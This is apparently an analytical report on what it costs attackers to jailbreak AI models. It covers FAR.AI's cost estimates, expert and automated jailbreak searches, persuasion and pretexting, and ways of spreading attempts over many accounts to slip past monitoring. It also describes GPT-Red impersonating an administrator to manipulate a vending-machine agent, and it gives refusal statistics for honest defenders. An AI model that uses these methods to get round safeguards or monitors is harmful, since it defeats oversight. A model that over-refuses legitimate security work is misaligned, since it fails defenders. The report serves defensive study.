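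FAR.AI's own estimate is more elaborate. It describes an attacker who wants a single universal jailbreak in one domain and stops on finding it. This attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than 4 succeed, and otherwise goes on to 103 requests to confirm that it is reliable. The number 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation. With that many requests, an attack that really works 75% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing as something better, while one that works 85% of the time has an 80% chance of passing. The estimated cost is

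cost = *a* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N*/*W*) × *R*

*a* is the average price of one request, and *s* is the share of candidates that survive the screening. The bracket is the average number of requests per candidate. If one candidate in ten survives, this is 17.5, compared with 103 for an attacker who skips the screening. *N* is the number of candidates and *W* is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so *N*/*W* replaces 1/*p*. The team also marks down candidates with mediocre success rates when calculating *W*. *R* corrects for duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful attacks have nothing in common and grows as they share more techniques.

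The correction for duplicates is questionable, because someone who draws at random from FAR.AI's own candidates would need about 16 draws to break Grok 4.5, however similar the 63 successes were. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for attackers with a different set of candidates, which may lack the one idea that most of the successes share.

On this estimate, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $102 for chemical weapons, $136 for radiological and nuclear, $164 for explosives and $206 for cybersecurity. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. Without the screening, the attacker would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. These prices depend a good deal on the method of calculation. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI puts Grok's cybersecurity price at $24, about a ninth of the $206 from the longer formula. The ranking of the models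 is more stable. When Timm's team varied the settings one at a time, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

The estimate is the same minimum, $14,200, for every combination of model and domain in which random search found nothing. These include Claude's cybersecurity defences and Grok's biological ones, so the estimate doesn't indicate which is stronger. A longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher minimum for the same defence.

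These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and that the provider doesn't stop the search. Testing the 16 or so candidates needed to break Grok 4.5 would involve about 640 plainly harmful requests in the first stage alone, which a company that monitors accounts could notice. If it banned four accounts during the search, replacing them at the prices in the earlier example would add to the $58 cost another $80 for ordinary accounts or $20,000 for vetted ones. Monitoring could therefore account for most of the cost of jailbreaking a model with weak filters, but FAR.AI's formula leaves it out.

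### Two results for GPT-5.6

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, just after the institute had found one in every round of its own testing. The tests differed in almost every respect:

| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | The week of 13 July 2026, after launch | Several rounds before launch |
| **Attacks** | 1,500 static attacks | Attacks that experts developed with live feedback |
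| **Access** | The ordinary programming interface | The monitor's reasoning, the policy wording and the classifiers' labels |
| **Requests** | Questions in five domains, some with one fixed follow-up | Cybersecurity requests, including long agentic tasks |
| **Result** | No universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

These results are compatible because Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks. Searching iteratively for attacks against each model would have been too expensive in a test of this size. They say adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop working. A clean result in their test shows that a model resists low-effort attacks, but the test was not meant to rule out success by a skilled person who learns from the model's replies.

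Part of the difference may come from repairs. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, so FAR.AI probably tested a stronger system. OpenAI also fixed everything that four private testing organisations had found in more than a month of work. The institute still expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Without a test of the launched version by the same experts, it's impossible to say how much the repairs, the privileged access and the testers' skill each contributed to the gap.

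GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. Six hours of expert work produced a universal cyber jailbreak, while FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced none. At $200 an hour, the expert work would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,200 minimum for random search against a model it couldn't break. The expert would have to charge more than about $2,300 an hour before random search could be cheaper. This comparison mixes different versions and levels of access, so the true ratio could be quite different. But it suggests that the best current safeguards have raised the cost of random search much more than the cost of skilled work. Software can also adapt to a target, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on its own automated searches.

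Neither measure accounts for how long the attacker can keep using a jailbreak. Spending six hours to develop one is more worthwhile if it works for a year than if the developer blocks it the next day and the attacker has to start again.

### What a casual attacker can afford

A casual user has an evening and perhaps enough money for a subscription. Many people could afford the $58 for Grok 4.5, but they would also need FAR.AI's software or the ability to write something like it. They also have cheaper options.

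The simplest attack is to repeat the request. Timm's team sent each of its 360 requests to every model ten times without any jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the ten replies gave real help. Claude Fable 5 answered none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each. Grok 4.5 answered 15, including 7 of the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear matters. Repeating a request is therefore a poor strategy against most of these models, though it takes little effort.

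Copying an existing jailbreak is more promising. FAR.AI says a simple search can find the components of some of its successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes. But someone with no skill can only paste in a prompt exactly as they found it, and those are the prompts companies are most likely to have blocked. Casual users benefit most between the time a jailbreak is published and the time it is fixed.

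They can also move to a model with weaker safeguards. Someone whom Claude Fable 5 has refused can put the same request to Grok 4.5 a minute later. If several models are good enough for the purpose, getting help takes only as much effort as breaking the weakest of them. Anthropic's investment still keeps Claude from being misused, but it does little to stop someone who is willing to switch models.

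Open-weight models are the extreme case. FAR.AI reports, on its page about the researcher *Lukas Struppek*, that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with success rates of 98–100% in every domain it tested, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. At a success rate of 98%, *c*/*p* is only about 2% more than the price of one attempt. FAR.AI considers the most alarming case to be a publicly available jailbreak originally developed for the model's predecessor, because it means an attacker doesn't need a recent method.

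In *Security Stress Test*, its account of the experiment, FAR.AI points out that a low-skill user can apply one fixed piece of text to many different requests. The developer also can't repair copies of the model that people have already downloaded, so a published jailbreak works on those copies for as long as anyone keeps them. A published jailbreak for a hosted model loses value as soon as the company responds.

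Timm and colleagues relied on this weakness. They used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write most of the harmful requests for their test, and had open-weight models rate the more technical requests because commercial models often refused.

DeepSeek's safeguards had a poor record before this. Early in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on an earlier model, DeepSeek R1, and all 50 had worked. A more recent test by the cloud company Ubicloud seems more favourable. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5 points on an established public benchmark of jailbreaks, compared with 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. But this was the company's own test on a subset of older attacks, and it gives little evidence about cost. A model can resist most of a well-known list and still cost almost nothing to break, because an attacker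 needs only one method that works and can choose it after seeing which ones fail.

A casual user who switches to an open-weight model loses some quality, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, cites outside estimates that the gap is four to eight months. If last year's models could already answer a request well, a strong safeguard on this year's flagship may delay a casual attacker only as long as it takes to open another program.

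## Automated attackers

Automated attackers come in three grades. Prepared-attack software sends jailbreaks that people wrote in advance, as FAR.AI's static search did. A conversational attacker is a language model that talks to the target and adapts its approach to the replies. An optimised attacker improves its attacks over many rounds against a particular target, sometimes by retraining the attacking model.

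Recent studies have examined each grade. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested software that chooses among known jailbreaks. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested whether models could talk other models into giving harmful answers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks optimised against them. The table shows what each grade needs. Most of its figures come from these studies.

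| | Prepared-attack software | Conversational attacker | Optimised attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | An ordinary account that shows replies | An ordinary account that shows replies | Replies alone for some methods; word probabilities, filter scores or the model's parameters for others |
| **Queries** | About 9,000 for practice, then one to five per request | Ten messages per conversation | Often 13 to 110 for a successful search, but 256,000 for one method that uses the parameters |
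| **Computing power** | Enough to run a model that judges the replies | The price of ten messages from a reasoning model | Hundreds of calls to a strong model, or the hardware to train one |
| **Human skill** | Running published code | Writing one set of instructions, or copying it | Expertise in machine learning, especially to design the score that guides the search |

### Choosing among known jailbreaks

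A non-expert can find dozens of published jailbreaks but may not know which will work on a given model. Testing all 70 jailbreaks in Shukla's study on all 9,036 practice requests would take about 630,000 queries. The team's software needs only one query per practice request. It treats the choice as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The software starts by picking jailbreaks at random. Another model judges whether each reply is harmful, and the software gradually favours the jailbreaks that have worked.

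The usual measure of such software is its regret, which is the success rate of the best single jailbreak, known only in hindsight, minus the software's own success rate. With a suitable algorithm, regret shrinks towards zero as the number of requests grows.

Shukla and colleagues then tried the software on 1,239 new requests and 15 open-weight models. With five jailbreaks allowed per request, the average success rate reached 97%. The software was most useful where jailbreaks that usually work well failed. On gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, one of the best all-round jailbreaks worked only 6% of the time, but the software found others that raised the rate to 49%.

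The 97% partly reflects weak targets, since these models gave harmful answers to 44% of the requests without a jailbreak. It also comes from single-turn tests, so it doesn't measure how well the models would resist attacks in a longer conversation.

A non-expert may not need the bandit algorithm. The same 9,036 queries would be enough to try each jailbreak about 129 times and keep the best one. Shukla's team shows that this simpler method can fail badly, succeeding 5% of the time compared with 67% for the bandit, but the team had picked an order of requests that would mislead it. With requests in random order, 129 trials measure a jailbreak's success rate to within about 9 percentage points, which should usually be enough to find a good one. This strengthens the study's main conclusion that non-experts can use published jailbreaks.

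There is much less evidence for commercial models. When the team practised on a small Llama model and applied the result to xAI's Grok, the success rate was 21%. That is below the 44% that plain requests achieved on the open-weight models, so it's unclear how much the jailbreaks contributed. Practice carried over better between related models. Practising on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 gave 87% success on the 27-billion version, two percentage points less than practising on the larger model itself. An attacker whose target has no open-weight relative may have to practise on the target, where the provider can monitor the attempts.

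### Models that talk to the target

Hagendorff's team used four reasoning models as attackers. Each received a harmful request and general instructions on how to pursue it, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models without human help. The 70 requests covered seven subjects, including cybercrime, drugs and weapons. Three models rated the replies from 0 to 5, and the team reserved the top score for answers a layperson could follow.

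The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests received a top-rated answer in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The success rate of a single conversation could be far lower. If all 36 conversations about a request were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 9.4% chance of success in each would be enough to produce the same overall rate.

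The separate results for attackers and targets are more informative:

| Attacker | Requests that succeeded against at least one target | Target | Requests that at least one attacker got answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

The same attackers and instructions succeeded about 30 times as often against DeepSeek-V3 as against Claude 4 Sonnet. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the difference shows that a developer can do a great deal to defend against this kind of attack.

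The conversations helped the attackers. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the 70 requests directly to the targets, no model gave a top-rated answer to more than 3. But some of the difference may come from the number of opportunities, since a target had one chance to comply with a direct request and up to 40 over ten turns with each of four attackers.

The attackers also had weaknesses unrelated to the target's defences. Qwen3 often gave away its plan or began trying to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded and refused to continue. Hagendorff's team warns of an "alignment regression", in which models that reason better also become better at breaking other models' safeguards. Four attackers are too few to establish such a trend, especially when one failed so often because of weaknesses like these.

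Automated attacks require little human skill. The researchers refined their instructions through extensive testing, but someone who copies the instructions can skip that work. A company whose model is used as the attacker could notice the misuse and close the account, but it couldn't do this to someone running an open-weight model privately.

### Attacks optimised against one defence

Nasr and colleagues tested new attacks on 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Ten of the defences address prompt injection, so only the other two results bear directly on jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a specially optimised instruction to the model's prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist harmful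 requests.

For both results, the team trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. The attacker proposed a text, saw the reply and a score, and tried again for up to five rounds. It went through 32 such sessions per request, for up to 160 attempts, and the training adjusted its parameters to favour whatever had scored well. The score drew on the target's word probabilities, and the attacker received the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked, neither of which a commercial chatbot would normally provide.

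The score needs careful design. In one test, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. Someone with the right expertise has to notice such shortcuts and correct the score, so automated optimisation still takes skilled work at the start.

A trained attacker may need little computing power to run. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey first published in 2024, describes billion-parameter attackers, trained by reinforcement learning, that jailbroke much larger models. The most demanding methods use the target's parameters to compute how to change the text. One well-known example takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a short string, yet Nasr's team considers this family of methods unreliable.

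The team tested most of the prompt-injection defences with a search that leaves the attacking model unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising attempts, another model rated the results, and the search ran for at most 800 queries. A standard static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defence, but the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. The two tests of GPT-5.6 showed a similar gap between static and adaptive attacks.

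The search also succeeded more often when it was given information about the defence. MELON is a defence that looks for hidden instructions by running the model a second time on a harmless task and comparing its actions in the two runs. Against one model protected by MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information.

People still did better than the search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios on which the search was also tested. The search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares one run of a program with hundreds of people. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. In 2025, then, the software was roughly as good as one keen competitor but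 worse than all the competitors combined. That gap may have closed since, as Anthropic reports that its automated system now finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined.

Commercial filters are also vulnerable to this kind of attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presents an automated search by the UK's AI Security Institute that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier, though it set off many flags.

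### The arithmetic of persistence

A program can keep trying after far more failures than a person can. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, a program with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts would therefore almost certainly fail against a program that can keep trying for a week.

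Real attempts aren't independent, because they face the same defence and often share a flaw. An average success rate of 0.1% per attempt could mean that one request in ten has a 1% chance per attempt and the other nine have none. In that case, 5,000 attempts at a randomly chosen request would have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

In Nasr's results, the search succeeded easily in some cases and failed in others however long it ran. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, it succeeded in 75% of cases, and half of those successes came within 58 queries. If every query in every case had the same chance of success, that early pace would imply a success rate of 99.8% by the 800th query. Instead, progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

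The attempts also aren't independent, because both sides can learn from them. Attackers can improve their later attempts, and a provider that studies the failed ones can make later ones less likely to succeed. Davies expects attacks to become more complex in areas that dedicated adversaries target, which suggests that he doesn't expect simple repetition to be enough there. So the formula can't predict when a particular system will fail. It is more useful for showing how much a defence gains by limiting the number of attempts.

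### Bans and monitoring across accounts

Bans make repeated attempts more expensive because attackers must buy replacement accounts. In a hypothetical example, an attacker makes 5,000 attempts at $0.05 each, for a total of $250. The provider flags 20% of the attempts and closes an account after five flags. The 1,000 flagged attempts therefore require about 200 accounts. At $10 each, the accounts add $2,000, which brings the total to $2,250 and raises the average cost per attempt from $0.05 to $0.45.

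That cost is more than twice the budget RAND assigns to an OC1 amateur, but less than a quarter of what it assigns to an OC2 professional. There are two obvious ways to raise it further.

If the provider improved the model's refusals enough to halve each attempt's chance of success to 0.05%, the attacker would need 10,000 attempts for the same 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the bill would double to $4,500. The attacker could still keep trying until the money ran out.

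Or the provider could look for connections between the accounts. Suppose it recognises the campaign after 50 flags in total and shuts all of it down. By then the attacker has made about 250 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is 22% instead of 99%. If the provider relied on better refusals alone and the attacker still made 5,000 attempts, the model would have to fail one-twentieth as often to achieve the same reduction.

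The 200 accounts look much less suspicious individually than together. Each appears to belong to an unrelated user who made about 25 attempts and received five flags, but together they have sent 5,000 related messages, a fifth of them flagged. The AI Security Institute recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for such patterns across traffic, because checks on single interactions are a poor defence against the institute's own search.

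Linking several accounts to one attacker is harder than counting flags, because the attacker can vary payment details, network addresses and wording. Honest users can also look like a coordinated attack, for instance when a hundred students on a security course work on the same exercise. A provider that closes accounts too readily will punish these users, but waiting for certainty gives the attacker more attempts.

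OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5.6 allows for doubtful cases. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may order a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to sensitive capabilities or ban it. These measures apply to single accounts and don't show how well OpenAI can recognise one attacker using 200 accounts.

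Monitoring is least useful against quick attacks. In several of Nasr's tests, the median successful search took 13 or 14 queries. At the hypothetical flag rate of 20%, that would produce two or three flags, too few to close an account. A ten-turn conversation would produce about two. A provider therefore needs safeguards that force attackers into a long search, so that monitoring has more to detect.

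Attackers can also do most of their searching on a model other than the target. At the same invented prices, the 9,036 practice queries in Shukla's study would cost about $450 in messages and another $3,600 in accounts if sent to the target. Practising on an open-weight model avoids the bans, and the attacker can then try a short list of attacks on the target. The result on Grok suggests that these attacks may not transfer well, but an attacker who needs only one success can accept a low success rate.

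### OpenAI's own search

Developers can run the same kinds of search on their own systems and fix the weaknesses they find. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips to look for universal jailbreaks. Its methods included optimisation, reinforcement learning and searches that use extra computing power during the attack. That is about 29 days of work for 1,000 chips. At an assumed price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost about $1 million, RAND's entire budget for an OC3 operation.

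OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the attacker had to get past the safeguards across hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance, so any protection had to come from the blocking. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

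The fall to zero applies only to that attack. The AI Security Institute's experts kept finding others, as the comparison with FAR.AI's results showed. They had privileged access, but OpenAI's own researchers presumably had at least as much. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort, and it plans to keep its automated search running for as long as the model is in use.

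### Computing power and the last move

An automated search for jailbreaks covers only the kinds of attack that its designers thought to include and know how to score, and more computing power does little to find other kinds. Large developers have more computing power than almost any attacker, nobody bans their test accounts, and they can see why a classifier blocked a message. Even so, OpenAI's search missed jailbreaks that a small group of experts found.

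Nasr's results suggest that moving last is an important advantage. The attackers could study published academic defences that would not change in response, and a search of a few hundred queries was often enough to defeat them. The results are weaker evidence about commercial systems, because a company can change a hosted model's safeguards during the attack.

How much the company gains from this depends on what the attacker wants. A repair the next day makes no difference to someone who needed a single answer. But if a project lasts 100 days and the company finds and blocks each jailbreak after ten days, the attacker has to search about ten times. At the invented price of $2,250 per search used earlier, ten searches would cost $22,500, more than twice an OC2 budget. The price per search would probably rise as well, since each repair removes one of the easier jailbreaks.

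For hosted models, the developer's ability to update defences after an attack seems to matter more than raw computing power, though computing power helps with those updates. It lets a developer reproduce a reported jailbreak, test thousands of variations and check the repair before deploying it. It can't help with an attack the developer hasn't detected, so the advantage depends on monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this advantage at release, because it can't update copies that others have downloaded.

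## Professional social engineers

A professional social engineer hopes to succeed in a few conversations that look like ordinary work, which gives a provider's monitoring less to detect than the many failed attempts of an automated search. This takes a credible pretext, fluency in the language of the profession being imitated, and the patience to escalate requests gradually. Someone who poses as a penetration tester has to know how testers describe a job and which questions a real tester would never need to ask. Little of this costs money, so RAND's budgets are a poor guide to how dangerous these attackers are.

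A social engineer can try to deceive the model, or the staff who grant accounts, exemptions and trusted access. A model can't phone the company that a user claims to work for. It also usually doesn't remember earlier conversations, so the attacker can rehearse a story until it works. An employee can phone the company, ask for documents and warn colleagues about a suspicious applicant. But deceiving an employee is more useful to the attacker, because an exempt account works until somebody withdraws it, whereas a deceived model may refuse again in the next conversation. Staff may not be much harder to fool, either, since RAND's experts thought that even amateurs would often succeed. A social engineer who gets a job at the AI company under a false name becomes an insider.

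### Persuading a model

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the persuasion techniques that work on people also work on models. The researchers held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, using seven techniques from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity). They compared prompts that used each technique with matching prompts that didn't. The model complied with 33.3% of requests without persuasion and 72.0% with it.

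In each of Meincke and colleagues' conversations, the user asked the model either to call them a jerk or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a regulated drug commonly used as a local anaesthetic. The model insulted the user 72% of the time when told that a famous AI developer had vouched for the request, compared with 32% when told that someone who knew nothing about AI had vouched for it. When the user asked for a milder insult first, the rate rose from 19% to 100%.

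These results are weak evidence about dangerous requests. An insult that the user has asked for harms nobody, and the model agreed to a third of the requests without any persuasion, so its training against them can't have been strong. A request for help with a weapon would also have to get past classifiers that screen the answer. Depending on their wording, the prompts without persuasion obtained the insult from 2% to 90% of the time, so the averages depend heavily on which wordings the team chose.

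The team then ran a larger study of newer models, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). They held 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, and asked for help synthesising six controlled drugs or ingredients. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a technique, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

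Building up to the request in small steps had the largest effect. Compliance rose from 47% to 83% when the user first got an answer about an easier, related substance, while an appeal to authority raised it only from 25% to 35%. Meincke's team warns against treating this as a general ranking, because the effects varied with the wording. Apart from any effect of commitment, the easier question may also help because its answer gives the model relevant chemistry to build on.

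Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, the school's own account of the study, gives a more extreme example. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when it supposedly came from a stranger and 66% of the time when it supposedly came from a relative, though the drug was equally dangerous in both cases. But the account exaggerates the overall result when it says that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance. According to the pooled percentages, the odds slightly less than doubled, and the compliance rate rose by less than half.

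The larger study doesn't show that persuasion works on the most dangerous requests. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused to help with and sometimes didn't, which left out the requests that companies guard most closely. They also tested the smaller, cheaper models in each company's range.

It is also unclear whether models have become more resistant. The gain from persuasion shrank from about 39 percentage points in the first study to 16 in the second, and the newer models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. But the studies used different requests and different models, and Meincke and colleagues attribute the larger effect in the first study partly to its easier request.

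Looking ordinary may matter as much as being persuasive. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models screened harmful requests disguised in eight ways. Five of the disguises contained conspicuous signs of an attack, and the models let through an average of 0% to 16% of those requests, depending on the disguise. The other three made the requests resemble everyday questions or tasks, and the averages rose to 50% to 75%. Eight disguises are too few to isolate the cause, but the results suggest that attackers do better when their pretext looks like normal work.

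### People and automated attackers compared

In 2024, skilled people were much better at jailbreaking than automated attacks were. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers 30 minutes each to get past four defences built on a small Llama model. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests. On the three defences where a direct comparison was possible, the testers succeeded 20 to 65 percentage points more often than six automated attacks combined.

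The human testers could hold a conversation, and more than 90% of their successes took more than one turn, whereas each automated attack was a single message. Their greater success may therefore be due more to conversation than to their being human. Li's team warned that the result does not prove human testers are superior, and pointed out that they cost far more.

Knowledge of the subject also seems to have mattered. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity, and found it hard to recover hazardous biological knowledge within half an hour from a model whose developers had tried to remove it. Even after the researchers lifted the time limit for that part, the testers did worse than on the other requests. This fits the idea that social engineers need to know the profession they pretend to belong to.

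Automated attackers can now hold conversations, and later comparisons are less favourable to people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attempts at the same challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most of them, especially those that required systematic exploration. People sometimes did better when a challenge required creative reasoning.

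In the prompt-injection competition discussed earlier, an automated search did about as well as one keen participant. Nasr and colleagues explain why a fair comparison is difficult. An average over all participants includes many beginners, so it understates what a skilled person can do. Counting attempts instead favours people, because they craft each attempt slowly while a program can make hundreds. The search found no strategy that the researchers considered completely new.

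OpenAI has since built a much stronger automated attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The training took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded far more often than the human competitors had. It also devised a type of attack that was new to the researchers, although another team discovered it independently. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of situations it misses. The comparison covered only prompt injection, so it doesn't show whether GPT-Red or people are better at jailbreaking.

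GPT-Red can also use a pretext. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and deals with customers in a chat channel. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

Human experience still helps a good deal against weakly defended models, as FAR.AI's expert-built attacks showed. Against stronger systems, humans' remaining advantages are probably inventing new situations, knowing a profession from the inside and dealing with staff.

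### The tester and the spy

Better training may not protect a model against a good pretext, because a real security tester and a spy can send it the same words. If the model has only those words to go on, then however carefully it reads them, it can't help the tester without also helping the spy.

The argument is valid. If *x* is the conversation, the model helps with some probability *f*(*x*), which is the same whoever typed *x*. A more intelligent model may have a better *f*, but *f* still has only one value for each conversation. Refusing at random doesn't help, because the refusals would fall equally on both users. However, the argument shows only that a developer can't perfectly separate the two users by their words alone, and a developer can still do a good deal without perfect separation.

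The model can take into account how many honest people send the same words. Let *s* be the share of senders who are malicious, *B* the benefit of helping an honest one and *H* the harm of helping a malicious one. Helping does more good than harm on average when (1 − *s*)*B* is greater than *sH*, that is, when *s* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the model should help only if fewer than about one sender in 1,000 is malicious.

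This is a sensible way to treat a routine question that thousands of administrators might ask about network logs. It is less useful for a rare request with potentially catastrophic consequences, because nobody knows *s* or *H* with any confidence. The share can also change, because more attackers will use a pretext once they learn that it works.

The model can also give a limited answer, such as how to detect and repair a flaw, without the code that exploits it. The tester and the spy still get the same answer, but it is more useful for defending a system than for attacking one. Suppose that 2% of senders are spies, and that a full answer brings each honest sender 10 units of benefit but does 1,000 units of harm in the hands of each spy, while a defensive answer brings 6 units of benefit and does 20 units of harm. On average, the full answer does about 10 units of net harm per sender and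 the defensive answer does about 5.5 units of net good, so the defensive answer is also better than refusing. However, a tester who has to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw would still not get the help they need.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests whether models can adjust their answers in this way. It presents the same task in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. A good model should answer the benign version fully, limit its help with the ambiguous one, and refuse or redirect the malicious one. But the versions differ in wording, so the test measures how a model responds to intent visible in the text, and a spy who copied the benign version would get the full answer.

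Xu and colleagues surveyed people about how cautious models should be with everyday requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Opinions varied by person and by request, but many respondents wanted models to answer some of these requests despite the potential for misuse.

The assumption that both users send the same words becomes less realistic as the conversation gets longer. A tester will usually keep to the client's systems, ask how to fix what they find, and write a report. A spy can imitate this, but only by spending time on work they don't need. Once the spy asks about a system outside the supposed job, their messages no longer match the tester's. If the model is working as an agent, its actions also reveal which systems the user is targeting. These differences appear too late if the first answer gave the spy everything they needed.

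The developer can also know more than the model. If it has checked the tester's identity outside the chat, it can treat the two users differently even when their messages are identical. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described such checks for dual-use capabilities as hypothetical, but Anthropic now has a trusted access scheme. The check must also cover the user's purpose, since a qualified tester could be a spy. Such a scheme also gives social engineers a reason to target the staff who run it instead of the model.

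### What refusals cost honest professionals

If a developer has only the words of a request to go on, it can't refuse a spy without also refusing a tester who asks for the same thing. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse honest defenders. Its 2,390 requests came from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for analysing malware, two of the tasks where defenders most need help.

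Claiming to be authorised didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which the user mentioned being on the defending team or in an approved competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Only about 6% of requests contained such a statement, and students may have added it mainly to requests that already looked risky. When the researchers removed the statements, refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements were partly responsible. But the researchers seem to have reworded only the refused requests, some of which might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

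Campbell's team suggests that models may have learned to associate these claims with jailbreaks, because attackers also make them. In the Wharton experiments, appeals to authority instead increased compliance. A claimed credential may therefore help or hurt, depending on the subject and the wording. An attacker has time to try several versions, but an honest professional responding to a break-in may not.

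The three models in this study date from 2024, so the percentages may not describe current systems. But Claude Fable 5 still blocks dual-use requests from honest testers. These testers often have to use the tools their employer has approved, while attackers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

Campbell and colleagues recommend that models judge the user's intention instead of reacting to words associated with attacks. This should help honest users whose wider conversation makes their purpose clear. But it can't distinguish them from a spy who supplies the same context, and a model that believed every typed claim of authorisation would be easy to fool. Authorisation is reliable only if it reaches the model by a route the user can't write to, such as a setting on a vetted account.

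### Splitting a project into innocent parts

Many harmful projects consist of steps that look harmless in isolation, so a social engineer can ask for them one at a time and may never need to send a suspicious request. According to MITRE, the operators behind the GTG-1002 campaign broke their attacks into tasks and also adopted false personas.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally defines an attacker who has a harmful aim *h* and divides it into requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, which together are enough to achieve *h*, though no single request is. A safeguard that examines each message alone, and blocks only those that would achieve *h* by themselves, must let every request through. Greater accuracy wouldn't help, because the safeguard already classifies each message correctly by that standard.

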